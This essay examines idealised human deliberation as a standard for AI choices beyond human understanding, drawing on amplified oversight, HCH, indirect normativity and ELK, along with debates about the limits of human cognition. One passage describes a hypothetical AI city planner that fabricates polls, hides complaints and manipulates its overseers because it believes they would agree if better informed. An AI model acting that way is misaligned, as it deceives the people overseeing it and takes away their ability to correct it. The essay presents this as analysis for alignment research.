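# Idealised human deliberation as a standard for AI choices beyond human understanding

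## What it means to ask what a fully informed human would choose

Idealised deliberation is the thinking a person would do with more information, more time and fewer mistakes than in real life. Philosophers have used the idea to explain what is good for someone. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, it also serves as a standard for an AI's choices. The right choice is then the one a human would endorse if she knew everything relevant and could think for as long as she needed. This standard seems most useful when the AI is more capable than the people it serves, because their unaided approval is least reliable in that case, but that is also when the standard is hardest to interpret. If the AI's reasons are beyond any human's understanding, it is unclear whether the imagined person could judge the choice at all, or whether a human-level mind would reach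 the right answer even with unlimited time.

Google DeepMind has built a version of this standard into its safety plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue that once an AI is better than its overseers at a task, they struggle to tell its good outputs from its bad ones, much as a human would struggle to judge a move by AlphaGo, the company's Go-playing program. They propose "amplified oversight", which aims to let a human give feedback on a single output that is as good as she could give if she "understood all of the reasons that the AI system produced that output" and had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision. No real overseer meets that standard, so researchers try to approach it with methods in which AI systems help to expose each other's reasons and errors.

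The clause about understanding covers even reasons that the AI may be unable to put into words. Shah and colleagues call an AI misaligned when it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is any factor that the AI could in principle predict, which must therefore lie somewhere in the system or its training. For a language model, it is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect the factor. Shah and colleagues compare such factors to a person's unconscious biases. So the imagined overseer has to understand rules of thumb that training left in the system, as well as inferences from large statistical patterns or from concepts with no short description in natural language. They want oversight methods to take such reasons into account even when nobody can make them explicit,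 but it is not obvious what it would mean for a person to understand one.

But she need not be omniscient. If an AI designs a new compound without knowing it is destructive, Shah and colleagues class the harm as a mistake. She could approve the compound and still give perfect feedback by their definition. A fully informed person in the stronger sense has and understands every fact and reason that bears on the choice, including those the AI used.

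The clause about reflection replaces a more demanding one. Amplified oversight is a weaker version of a principle that the same paper calls informed oversight, under which people could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced its outputs and always correctly endorsed those outputs. In the weaker version, "correct" describes the decision the overseer reflects on, no longer the endorsement she reaches. The change makes no difference if a person who reflects without limit always endorses correctly, but whether she does is most of what is in dispute. Reflection would clearly remove some errors. Tired raters may reward an answer for its length or for matching their own opinions, and they would take back many such judgements on a second look. Extra hours may or may not help an overseer who lacks a concept.

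Shah and colleagues plan for AI systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. But they see no fundamental barrier to AI surpassing the human level, and their definition sets no limit on the gap between the AI and its overseer.

Members of the public also find something like this standard attractive. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, asked 150 people in the United States about AI that helps with autonomous vehicles and with allocating kidneys for transplant. Over a quarter called it essential that the AI decide much as they would "with sufficient time and information", and about another quarter called it very desirable. The online sample was small, and respondents probably pictured themselves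 on a good day, like the calm, rested physician in one of the paper's examples. The survey is therefore weak evidence that anyone wants to defer to a version of themselves who has come to understand a superhuman machine's reasons.

### Defining what we want, and approximating it

An earlier version of the standard gives the human time to deliberate but not the AI's reasons. Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Assuming we've solved X, could we do Y* (2018) recounts a discussion at an AI safety meeting. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, wanted to ask whether AI systems could safely carry out what humans want, so he needed a stand-in for what that is. In the comments below the post, he calls his stand-in "arbitrarily long deliberation", which means that what a single human wants is whatever she finally decides after taking as long as she likes. He thought this was a reasonable starting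 point, though not a perfect target for alignment.

Krueger's more useful contribution to the exchange was to distinguish a process that defines what we want from a means of approximating that definition. He had in mind what he called super-human feedback. The post *My use of the phrase super human feedback* uses the term for schemes that aim to outperform a single unaided human at giving feedback about her own intentions, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In Krueger's picture, an AI trained with such AI helpers should reach in seconds the same decision that the unaided person would take billions of years to reach. He worried that nobody can check this, because researchers can compare the AI with the person only on questions she settles quickly, and then hope that the match holds for the rest. He imagined two copies of himself, one with AI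 helpers and one without, reaching different decisions. He would trust the unaided copy more, because the helpers might have swayed the other.

Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, makes nearly the same distinction in an essay from the same year, *What is ambitious value learning?*. He treats defining the behaviour people would want from an AI and computing that behaviour as separate problems. For the definition, he allows hopelessly impractical schemes that use infinite computing power or ask a human arbitrarily many questions. Two of his examples are HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an imagined tree of copies of one person who pass each other sub-questions, and indirect normativity, which specifies an AI's goal by describing a process that would find the right goal.

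Nobody can think for a billion years, so the process can't be run, but a definition can still refer to thinking that never takes place. To attack the definition, a critic has to argue instead that the billion-year verdict would be wrong, or that there would be no single verdict.

It also seems possible for a definition to be sound even if every approximation of it fails. A commenter in the thread with Krueger asked him to suppose that a person's brain contains a scrambling function and a hidden state, neither of which she can observe by introspection. She can run the function once in each period, which changes the state and produces an output. After n runs she would report something definite, but nobody could train an AI to imitate the function, so no team of helpers could reach her report sooner. The commenter meant the function to represent philosophical thinking. Krueger was not persuaded,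 because the human in charge of such a scheme can ignore her helpers and decide alone. He granted, however, that a scheme short of time would have to divide the work into parallel pieces, and that some problems may not divide well.

Armstrong agreed that the distinction was useful but denied that anyone could yet draw it fully. His post compares Krueger's assumption with one a physicist might have made in 1933, who supposes that the nuclear chain reaction has been solved and asks whether we could then build a bomb. If "solved" means only that some collection of matter supports a chain reaction, the supposition is almost useless. If it includes detailed and workable plans, it already answers the question. The same problem arises with "what humans would answer after thousands of years of pondering". An AI might coerce or trick people during those years, so a good definition has to specify the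 conditions under which they ponder, but working out what counts as trickery is already a good part of the engineering problem. Krueger replied that, for the purposes of a discussion, one may assume that some tolerable way to specify manipulation exists. That seems right for the experiment he had in mind, but it doesn't help someone assess the definition itself, because the conditions of thinking are part of what they are assessing.

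In one scenario in the DeepMind paper, an AI helping to plan a city wants the same layout in every neighbourhood. It persuades the planners, fabricates polls and hides complaints. It knows that most people would dislike the plan, but believes they would agree "if they knew better". Shah and colleagues treat this as misalignment, and suggest that one possible cause is that the system in fact knows people would object if they had all the relevant information. An AI's opinion about what informed people would say only approximates the standard, and can be mistaken or self-serving even if the standard is well defined.

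### Two test cases

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, describes the practical dilemma in the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that people cannot understand. They can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do. Christiano's example leaves open why people cannot understand the argument, and there are at least two possibilities.

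In one case, which this report calls the long-chain case, the argument for a choice has ten million steps. A person could understand and check any one of them, but at a minute a step and 2,000 working hours a year, she would need about 83 years to check them all once. Shah and colleagues discuss a milder example, a legal contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify it, but they could quickly judge a flaw if a second AI pointed them to the few lines that contain it.

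In the missing-concept case, the options involve things for which people have no concept and no settled attitude. Suppose an AI has to choose between two ways of organising a society of artificial minds that can split, merge and share memories, and the two differ mainly in some quality of those minds' existence that no human language has a word for. Even if the argument for one of them were only ten steps long, a person could not say what the steps were about.

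Physics has milder examples of the same thing. In the AXRP episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong mentions energy and inertial mass, concepts that made sense only in a Newtonian universe and broke down when the speed of light turned out to be constant. Physicists replaced them, but a physicist who learned relativity did not have to ask himself whether he still cared about mass. With the artificial minds, the person has to learn the concept and also form an attitude to what it refers to, and her existing attitudes may not determine what that new attitude should be.

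### Whose mind does the thinking

Both cases change considerably depending on what the deliberator may do to herself. An unaltered deliberator may use notes, tools and any amount of time, but she keeps a human-level mind. A self-altering deliberator may improve her own mind, or build better minds and defer to them, before she answers. In the missing-concept case, she might spend her first thousand years redesigning her brain until she could form the concept, while an unaltered deliberator would have to rely on analogies, diagrams and patience. If one person says a human could understand anything given enough time, and another says some things are permanently beyond humans, they may be thinking of different deliberators rather than disagreeing.

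The definitions leave it unclear whether the idealised human may alter herself. Krueger's single human, who has as long as she wants, and DeepMind's human, who has unlimited ability to reflect, both sound unaltered. But a person with a billion years might well decide to change herself, and it would be odd to forbid that when the aim is to find out what she wants. One commenter under Shah's essay says he would make substantial use of any option to modify himself into a more efficient pursuer of his own ideals. However, an unaltered mind has to choose the first alteration before it has the understanding that the alteration should bring, and an error at that point carries through to everything after it. It is also unclear how much a person can change before the verdict stops being hers.

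### Four conditions on the verdict

Write V(n, s) for the verdict that a deliberator has reached after n steps of thought from starting point s. The starting point includes her beliefs, values and temperament, and also the order in which arguments will come before her. Possible verdicts are "choose A", "choose B" and "undecided". If her deliberation is to reach the ideal, four things have to hold:

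1. She can grasp the options. Otherwise V(n, s) is a verdict on something else, perhaps a simplified picture of them.
2. The verdict settles as n grows: for each s there is a number N such that V(n, s) = V(N, s) for every n > N. Write V(∞, s) for the settled verdict.
3. The settled verdict is the same for every reasonable starting point: V(∞, s) = V(∞, s′) for any reasonable s and s′.
4. That shared verdict is the right answer.

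Deliberation that meets conditions 2 and 3 converges. If the final verdict varies with the starting point or the order of the steps, the deliberation is path-dependent.

In the long-chain case, V should stay at "undecided" through ten million steps and then settle, provided the person catches every slip she makes. In the missing-concept case, condition 1 is hard to meet. Even if she acquires the concept, condition 3 may not hold, because her attitude to something she has never thought about may depend on how she first meets it. Her familiar values may also depend on which arguments she hears and in what order. In the discussion under Shah's essay, participants agree that a person who hears only one of two convincing moral arguments could end up with different considered goals than if she had heard only the other. One of them expresses a hope about condition 3, that the order of arguments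 will rarely make something he now considers very important drop out of his goals altogether.

Condition 2 is weaker than it looks. It guarantees that a person will eventually stop changing her mind, but not that she can tell when she has. She may have held the same view for a million years and still not have reached N.

The word "reasonable" in condition 3 also needs defining. The condition is empty if "reasonable" means "leads to the right verdict", but allowing every human starting point would include the fanatic's. One proposal in the same discussion is to begin with the person as she is now, ask how she would like her life to go while she works out her values (somewhere safe and supportive, say, with other people to talk to), and count only the verdicts she would reach in lives of that kind. Shah objects that this treats her present views about how her life should go as free of mistakes,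 and the proposer concedes that his own views almost certainly contain some.

What condition 4 adds depends on whether there is a right answer apart from the verdict. Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or would think of them. For them, deliberation is at best a good way to find moral truths, and people could meet the first three conditions and all be wrong together if they shared a bias that reflection never reached. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, raise a doubt that a realist can take at face value: some humans are sociopaths and sadists, and it is far from obvious that AI developers should align their systems with human preferences. People who deny realism hold either that no moral claims are true or that moral truths depend in some way on what people value. Those who hold the second view can say that the right answer is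 simply the verdict on which informed reflection settles, so condition 4 follows from the other three. Even then, it is hard to stop worrying about error. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, observes that judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard. A commenter under Shah's essay, who finds the idea of a "best" answer independent of human judgement obscure, still expects people always to be nervous about falling short of a standard they cannot properly describe. Whether or not realism is true, a unanimous, fully settled verdict could be wrong about the facts, such as whether Christiano's particle accelerator would work, because these do not depend on anyone's values.

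## The view that enough human deliberation is sufficient

The strongest case for trusting idealised deliberation comes from a series of constructions by Paul Christiano. In 2012 he described the ideal as one simulated person with an unlimited computer. He later preferred a tree of people who each think for a few days, and in 2021 he and two colleagues proposed a chain of people who each defer to someone slightly better informed. In every version, the person who starts may not understand the choice. She has to set off a process that will come to understand it, and Christiano thinks there is a good chance that an ordinary thoughtful adult can do that.

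### One person with an unlimited computer

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to define an AI's goal precisely without listing anything that people value. He starts from brain-imaging data for one person. A brute-force search finds a mathematical model of her brain, H, that explains the data. He then places H in an imagined environment, T, where she has a computer with unlimited speed and memory. She can run any program and think for as long as she likes. She then outputs a single number, U, and the AI's goal is to make U as large as possible.

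The definition of U fixes its value regardless of what happens in the world, just as the definition of pi fixes its millionth digit, so it is not obvious how an AI could raise U. But with unlimited computing power, the person can simulate the AI too and report a high number only if she approves of what it does. The AI then has a reason to behave as she would want, because its behaviour is part of the calculation. Christiano hoped that she could direct the AI in detail this way, even getting it to replace itself with a different sort of agent.

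Nobody has to run the calculation that defines U. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, an essay critical of the proposal, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but hard to compute exactly. Mathematicians can still estimate that number well, and Christiano wanted the AI to form reasonable beliefs about U in a similar way. People can be fairly sure that someone who had thought carefully would not give a high number to a world in which the AI tortures humans. An AI capable of any reasoning people can do would be equally sure, and would avoid torture without simulating anyone.

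One critic in the discussion of the post doubted that the AI could do this reasoning. Suppose the definition contains only a cryptographic hash of the brain scan, a string from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, plus an instruction to recover it by unlimited search. The definition still picks out the same person. People who know how it was made can say that she would object to torture, but an AI given only the formal definition can't work that out. One answer is that the AI could use the models people already have of each other, or ask them. The critic did not see what it would ask, or how people could reply when nobody knows how to formalise a word like "torture".

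The computer also lets the person get help. Christiano expected her to make herself a pleasant place to work and then create colleagues, who might be copies of herself, emulations of other people, or people from simulated worlds like Earth. Later the computer might run much stranger minds, including kinds that humans might one day modify themselves to become. He was willing to protect her from crashing the system with programs that take less than, say, a million years to run. But he rejected any overall cut-off because she has to be able to run programs of any length. An accidental endless loop could therefore leave U without a value, which he recognised as a catastrophic failure.

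To Christiano's knowledge, his proposal was the first precise specification of a goal to meet a standard he called "not terrible", meaning that an AI could pursue it without caveats or restrictions and the consequences would not obviously be terrible. He did not think it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, and he told readers that they wouldn't want to run an AI with these values. He valued the proposal because people could now state their objections exactly.

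They raised many objections. The person might go mad or change her values over such a long time alone. If human values turn out to be largely selfish, the simulated people might direct the AI to serve them instead of the biological humans outside. An AI that took the definition literally might use up the world's resources working out U before it knew what U favoured. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that any mathematical model of a brain will be wrong somewhere. That seems especially worrying here, since a small error in H has unlimited time to grow.

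### A tree of people who each think for a few days

Christiano's next definition gives each person much less to do. His Arbital essay *Implementing our considered judgment* starts from the observation that the answer to a complicated question usually depends on the answers to others. The length of a flight, for example, depends on the weather and the crew's competence, which in turn depends on the competence of each member. So he imagines a person who has a few days to answer a question, using all the usual tools (programs, experiments, conversations with friends). She can also put any other question to an oracle, which immediately replies with her own considered judgement about it, meaning whatever she would have written if she had started from that question with the same time, tools and oracle.

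The definition refers to itself, but it is not empty. Let J be any function that takes questions to answers, and write R_J(Q) for the answer the person gives to Q when J is her oracle. J reflects her considered judgement if

J(Q) = R_J(Q) for every question Q.

If that holds, another few days of thought with J's help would change none of the answers. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided J is allowed to give randomised answers.

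HCH is the same idea drawn as a tree. For example, the question might be whether White can force a win from a chess position in which White has two legal moves, *a* and *b*. The person at the top asks one copy of herself whether White wins after *a*, and another whether White wins after *b*. The copy who receives *a* sees that Black has two possible replies, and gives each resulting position to another copy. Both of these copies see that White can give checkmate at once, so they report a win. The copy above them concludes that White wins after *a* whatever Black does, and the person at the top answers yes, although nobody has looked more than one move ahead.

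By induction, the same procedure gives perfect answers about the whole game, provided the players prevent repeated positions from making the questions circular. Anyone who can carry out one step of a computation can also get the result of a very long one, as long as its working fits in a one-gigabyte file, by advancing it one step and asking a copy of themselves for the result of the rest. Long chains of argument are therefore not a problem in principle. An argument of ten million steps needs ten million copies, each checking one step.

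Christiano expects the method to help with messier questions too, such as how best to get to the moon. The person could divide the proposals by energy source, ask copies for the best proposal of each kind, and compare the results. She could also ask which methods to use, what she has overlooked, or where a design might fail. This reduces finding the best plan to reliably telling which of two plans is better. But a search through enough plans may turn up one very persuasive but wrong plan, so the comparisons must be reliable. Christiano suggests repeating them in different ways and asking before each step whether it might introduce an error.

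Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* calls the tree the best available precisely specified model of a person's "enlightened judgment", though "a pretty problematic model" with few competitors. The tree has the advantage of being more clearly defined than a single person thinking for ten thousand years. The result of that much thought could depend on where the person lives and what happens to her, whereas HCH specifies a person, a computer and a few days. Nobody in the tree lives through the whole deliberation, so nobody has time to become bored or deranged by it.

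HCH is also easier to approximate. Suppose a learning system can predict the person's answers. It answers nearly all questions alone, but about 1% of the time the real person takes her few days to answer a training question, consulting the system as she works, and her answer is added to its training data. If its predictions were perfect, its answers would satisfy the equation above. She can answer every training question within days because the system's earlier predictions replace all the thinking further down the tree. This partly answers Krueger's worry about checking an AI on slow questions, though errors in those predictions would still affect answers higher up the tree.

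But a tree of people who each think briefly differs from one person thinking for a long time. A participant in a later discussion compared the tree to an infinite bureaucracy, in which every thought has to be split into pieces that one person can finish in the time allowed. People can only guess how much such a bureaucracy could do. Another participant guessed that ten levels of people, with one day and ten questions each, could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity. That would take about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. The person who had asked for the estimate replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

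The equation may also have more than one solution. Christiano considers an answer V that spreads like a virus, because anyone who reads V in reply to a sub-question gives V as her own answer. If every answer is V, the equation holds but the tree's judgement is worthless. He thinks such an extreme case is unlikely, because people can answer some questions directly and would not answer those with V. But when sub-questions depend on each other in a circle, the definition does not determine which solution counts. He compares the problem to computing with unreliable parts, where success depends on whether an error-correcting step removes more errors than it adds. He expects careful people to remove more than they add, but this is an intuition that he does not prove.

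### Deferring to slightly later people

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, is mainly about how to train an AI to report truthfully what it knows, but an appendix considers what people could do with such an AI if it answered only questions they already understand. They could not simply ask how good an action's consequences would be. To judge the far future, they might need to know whether some alien form of life has moral value, and they may lack the concepts for that. The appendix proposes a way to handle this missing-concept case without teaching anyone the concept today.

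A person today has useful opinions about what happens to her in the next 24 hours. If the AI truthfully answers her questions about the possible tomorrows, she can say which future version of herself she would most like to hand the decision to. By default she picks a version from the near future, since she trusts people very like herself. She may pick someone else if she is about to die, or if she thinks another person would choose more wisely. That delegate then picks a delegate in the same way, and so on. People later in the sequence have learned more, and eventually some of them understand the far-future question well enough to judge it. The AI predicts what they would want and works towards it. While people deliberate, the AI also has to keep them safe and gather resources that they can later use as they wish.

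When asked what was wrong with the 2012 definition, Christiano partly conceded the old objection about the hash. An AI might be able to acquire power but unable to reason about such an abstract definition of its goal. The new version relies on easy predictions about people and on predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI would need to make anyway. It also fits the kinds of answers he thought researchers could realistically get from an AI.

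A lesser worry was that the person in the 2012 version is in a situation unlike any real one, so she might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones. Christiano said at the time that if he found himself in an obviously hypothetical world, his views about the moral importance of hypothetical people would change. In the staged version, the delegates should ideally be indistinguishable from people who will really exist, with an AI that is really defending them. They can think about their own future without having to imagine they are choosing a goal for somebody else's machine.

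A second benefit is human control. According to a reply in *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, a discussion of the plans of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, people should decide when and how AI enters their moral deliberation. Otherwise competition may force them to deploy an AI early and accept whatever it does to their values.

The staged version also has weaknesses. Suppose someone who wants a universe full of paperclips chooses an advertisement that will gradually lead a person to want the same, without her noticing. She has no strong preference today about which advertisements she sees, so she would happily defer to the version of herself who sees this one. *Eliciting latent knowledge* proposes comparing many futures that look equally good to her now. If nearly all her future selves think the paperclips are a bad idea and one disagrees, the AI should discount the one. But this can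 go wrong if the unusual future is the healthy one. In the report's hypothetical example, most changes to the composition of the air would slowly drive people mad. Most of her future selves would then be mad, and a simple majority rule would favour their judgement, so the report adds a presumption in favour of the conditions to which humans are adapted.

Another difficulty arises when a delegate becomes wiser and sees that something in her past was a mistake. If she reports it, the AI might steer towards a different future in which she never exists, so she has a reason to keep quiet. Christiano said that, because of problems like this, he did not think the strongest form of the scheme could work, and that it was unclear how to handle them.

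### Why being good enough to start might suffice

All these constructions rely on an argument about delegation. A person facing a problem that is too hard for her can still recognise someone or something better placed to work on it, such as a team of copies, herself after a year of study, or a program she has tested carefully. She can choose this successor without solving the problem, much as a patient can choose a competent surgeon without knowing how to operate. If each successor is at least as good at choosing the next, the process keeps improving and at some point reaches a deliberator who can solve the problem. Only this final deliberator therefore needs to be able to grasp the options.

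Christiano applies this reasoning widely. He says he would happily settle for a very good machine rather than an ideal one, because people could then ask it to design a much better successor. In 2012 he wanted to spend scarce effort on avoiding catastrophe and leave as much philosophy as possible to people under less time pressure. In *Indirect decision theory*, he sees some reason to study the theory of rational choice now, but is not convinced that an AI couldn't do the work instead.

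The argument is attractive because it requires so little of the starter, but it requires a lot of the steps that follow. Suppose each hand-over has one chance in a thousand of going wrong in a way that nobody later repairs, and that these risks are independent. After a thousand daily hand-overs, which take less than three years, the chance that none has gone wrong is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. After ten thousand, it is less than one in twenty thousand. If instead each hand-over is half as likely to go wrong as the one before, the total risk stays below one in five hundred, however many there are. These numbers are only illustrative, and later people may well repair some earlier mistakes, but the deliberators still have to become more reliable at choosing successors or repairing mistakes, not just more knowledgeable.

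The argument also depends on the deliberator being able to alter themselves. If the 2012 person had to stay unaltered, a human-level mind would have to understand the final choice. The staged version likewise needs the delegates to get smarter. If every delegate has the same concepts and abilities as the first, a thousand years of deferral may add facts without producing anyone who can understand the options.

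HCH is a less clear case, since none of its members changes. But a tree that can carry out any computation that fits in its files can, in principle, run a program for a mind far more capable than its members. Each copy would carry out one step without knowing what the program is for, and the person at the top might receive an answer that no one in the tree understands. She could still have good reasons to trust it if copies of her had checked the program's design and tested it, but her verdict would rest on those reasons rather than on understanding the options. Christiano can therefore accept that unaltered humans will never understand some ideas, so long as they can recognise something better to defer to.

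### The village fool

In the 2012 discussion, one reader who welcomed the proposal also raised what may be its most serious problem. The simulated person presumably has to be above some minimum level of intelligence, because "a village fool would fail". The reader asked how he could convince himself that an ordinary intelligent human is above that level. A fool with unlimited computing power might never think of building a wiser successor, or might build a bad one and trust it. If there is such a minimum level, being cleverer than the fool doesn't show that we have reached it.

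An answer in the same thread instead requires only that the AI realise roughly what the definition is doing. If people can reason about what the process would produce, an AI as intelligent as they are can too. The argument explicitly assumes that the process works, and for the reasons people believe it does, which is what the reader wanted to establish.

In the Arbital essay on considered judgement, Christiano gives the example of a four-year-old whose considered judgement about political economy would probably be no better than her first reaction, however many copies of herself she could consult. He also concedes that his own judgement would not be reasonable if he had only a few seconds for each question. A smarter version of ourselves might likewise conclude that the process was fine but we were not clever enough to carry it out.

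He still thinks there is a good chance that adults have a property the child lacks, which he calls universality. Adults know to ask how they should approach a question, and a few days gives them time to use the answer. In his chess example, the child would play terribly even if she could consult her considered judgement, but an adult who could do the same would probably play perfectly.

The chess example shows that the process can fail for one person and succeed completely for another who is only modestly more able, and that adults are able enough for it to succeed in at least one case. An adult who can follow the rules, divide a position into its possible moves and combine the reports needs no talent for chess.

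But chess is unusually favourable because its rules determine how to divide every question, and each line of play ends in a position whose result anyone can read off the board. The choice between two societies of artificial minds has neither feature. A copy at the bottom of the tree might receive a question that uses the missing concept and have no way to recognise a correct answer. She could ask how to approach the question, which the child would not do, but another copy who lacks the same concept would answer her.

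Choosing the starter well would also help. Christiano's hopes for HCH are limited to a human who is "suitably prudent and wise". The people involved could also spend years beforehand learning the most important considerations and known traps. These measures would bring the starter closer to the top of the human range, but the threshold may still lie above that range. Christiano also notes that a more guarded human makes the system less capable, though more likely to reflect her interests. The guardedness that protects her from a bad successor may also keep her from accepting a good one whose reasons she can't follow.

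Christiano also considers what follows if adults turn out not to be universal. The child's failure would then strongly suggest that we will get the wrong answer too, but he thinks this might be acceptable, because our considered judgement would probably still be much wiser than we are. That seems a reasonable argument for using such a process instead of relying on tired human raters. It may also be enough for intent alignment, the more modest aim he describes in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), which is that an AI should be trying to do what people want. But it does not support the claim that enough deliberation is sufficient, since a judgement can be much wiser than ours and still pick the wrong society for the artificial minds.

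## The view that human minds have limits that time does not remove

Christiano's argument works only if the deliberator starts out capable enough, and probably only if she is also free to change herself or defer to something better. Several writers think that an unaltered deliberator would never grasp some truths. If one of those truths bears on an AI's choice, she might still be undecided after a billion years of thought, or she might have answered a simpler question that she mistook for the real one.

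At least three kinds of limit could keep a person from reaching an answer, however long she deliberates. With a capacity limit, she can't hold enough parts of the problem in mind at once to see how they affect each other. With a concept limit, she can't form a concept that the answer requires, however patiently anyone explains it. With a discovery limit, she would understand the right idea if somebody gave it to her, but she would never think of it herself. Evidence for one of these limits is often no evidence for the others, and a remedy for one often does little for the others. A notebook, for example, helps much more with capacity than with concepts.

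### A dog with a thousand years to think

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) considers whether people could keep a superhuman machine confined. He has the reader imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the captive's own time, he argues, the captive could surely come up with advice that happened to set them free. Vinge calls such a fast but otherwise human-equivalent mind "weakly superhuman". To convey how much more a strongly superhuman mind might be, he imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would produce any human insight.

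Vinge clearly expects the answer to be no. At a million times normal speed, the dog's mind would get through the thousand years in less than nine hours, but few people would expect it to have proved that there is no largest prime number. Vinge adds that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first, so the example counts only against an unaltered deliberator.

The example of the dog shows that for some minds no amount of time is enough. Christiano accepts this, since he says much the same about a four-year-old. It is harder to draw conclusions about adult humans from this example, because a dog has all three limits at once: it can't follow a long argument, has no concept of a prime number, and would never think to look for a proof. A human facing a superhuman AI may have only one of these limits, or perhaps none that matters.

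Vinge's view also makes it harder to say what counts as an unaltered human. He regarded better access to information as an increase in intelligence, and thought that a person with a PhD and a good computer of the time could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. If he is right, a deliberator with notes and tools is a more capable thinker than the same person without them, even though her brain has not changed.

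### Speed and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws a similar contrast in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group, summarises the three forms he describes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and does best on tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, though it need not be better or faster at the things they can do. Krueger's person who thinks for billions of years resembles a speed superintelligence and HCH resembles a collective one, but neither has any obvious advantage in quality.

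Bostrom treats quality as separate partly because of evidence from animals. He thinks the brains of elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than ours, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies, but none of these animals has complex language or much ability to reason abstractly. He concludes that much of the human advantage comes from specific features of the brain. He also draws on narrow deficits in people, such as amusia. Someone born with it can't recognise a simple tune, although the rest of her mind works normally, so general intelligence does not automatically make up for missing specialised circuitry. Another mind could therefore have talents that no human has, even with no more computing power than a human brain.

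Bostrom expects the problems that need such talents to have many interdependent parts and no steps that anyone could check separately. Some might need new ways of representing the world that are too deep or complicated for present-day humans to discover or use. This description covers the capacity and discovery limits, and possibly the concept limit. He even speculates that philosophy has progressed so slowly because the human cortex is unsuited to it, and compares our greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. If so, that would be a problem for a standard that relies on people to reflect about what matters. But slow progress is weak evidence for his explanation, because philosophy would also progress slowly if many of its questions had no answers.

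But Bostrom's view is more compatible with Christiano's than it first appears. Bostrom distinguishes what a mind can do directly from what it can do by first developing other minds or technologies, which he calls its indirect reach. Each of the three forms of superintelligence could in time produce the others, so they all have the same indirect reach. Present-day humans share it, provided we can eventually create some form of superintelligence. Only a deliberator who alters herself can use this indirect reach, and having it doesn't guarantee that the mind she creates will want what she wanted.

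### Whether humans are already universal

The physicist David Deutsch holds that humans are universal explainers, meaning roughly that people can come to understand anything that can be explained. In his view, humans have crossed a threshold that dogs have not, and there is no higher threshold for a superintelligence to cross. He therefore rejects the idea that humans might be to some other mind what dogs are to us.

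In *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a comment on Bostrom's chapter, a reader points out that a person can carry out the steps of a Turing machine, an idealised computer thought to be able to compute anything computable. Given enough time and paper, she could therefore solve every problem that a quality superintelligence could solve by computing. The reader asks whether such a superintelligence is then any different from a fast human.

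The argument seems to show that a person can get past her capacity limit and produce the right answer, but not that she would understand the options. Like the copies in HCH, someone who works through a superhuman program by hand could write down "choose A" with no idea why A is better. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book and never learns any Chinese.

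Deutsch's claim is about understanding, so the fact that people can follow instructions is not enough to establish it. The claim is true only if humans can reach every true explanation by extending what they already understand. The history of science gives him some support, because people have repeatedly learned to think about things that had seemed unthinkable, such as curved space. It is hard to know what evidence would count against him, because if an AI produced an explanation that no human could ever follow, we might be unable to tell it from nonsense.

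### How many things a person can consider together

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tried to measure the capacity limit in *How many variables can humans process?* They used statistical interactions because people cannot easily break them into smaller problems. Suppose fertiliser raises crop yields. In a two-way interaction, it helps more in wet soil than in dry soil. In a three-way interaction, the extra benefit of wet soil is larger for wheat than for barley. In a four-way interaction, this difference between wheat and barley is larger in spring than in autumn. Most readers will have begun to lose track by the four-way interaction, and a five-way interaction adds one more variable.

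The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all with experience of interpreting this kind of data. They saw the interactions as bar graphs and had to complete descriptions to match. They were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Halford and colleagues concluded that four related variables are at the limit of what people can process. *The Magical Mystery Four*, a review of working memory, reports a similar limit of three to five meaningful items for the central memory store in young adults.

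These participants were experts with the graphs in front of them, so neither inexperience nor forgetting the data explains their failure well. The study was small, though, and it tested people over a session rather than over years of practice. The study also suggests how an overloaded deliberator might go wrong without noticing. According to the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, confidence fell along with performance, but a worker under such a load may also revert to a simplified version of the task that omits some aspects. If the deliberator did this and thought for another million years, her verdict would settle, but it would be a verdict on the simplified version.

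The obvious reply is that she could work it out on paper. If each of five variables has two values, the graph has 32 bars. She can subtract the bars in pairs to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get 8, and continue until she has one number, which measures the five-way interaction. That takes 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers. The philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry argue along these lines that the limits of an unaided mind don't determine the limits of human understanding, because people also think with notation, instruments and each other. Their reply seems very strong against the capacity limit. A person can also learn to treat a complicated structure as a single item, as a physicist does with energy, and the limit of three to five applies to the number of items, not to how much each one contains.

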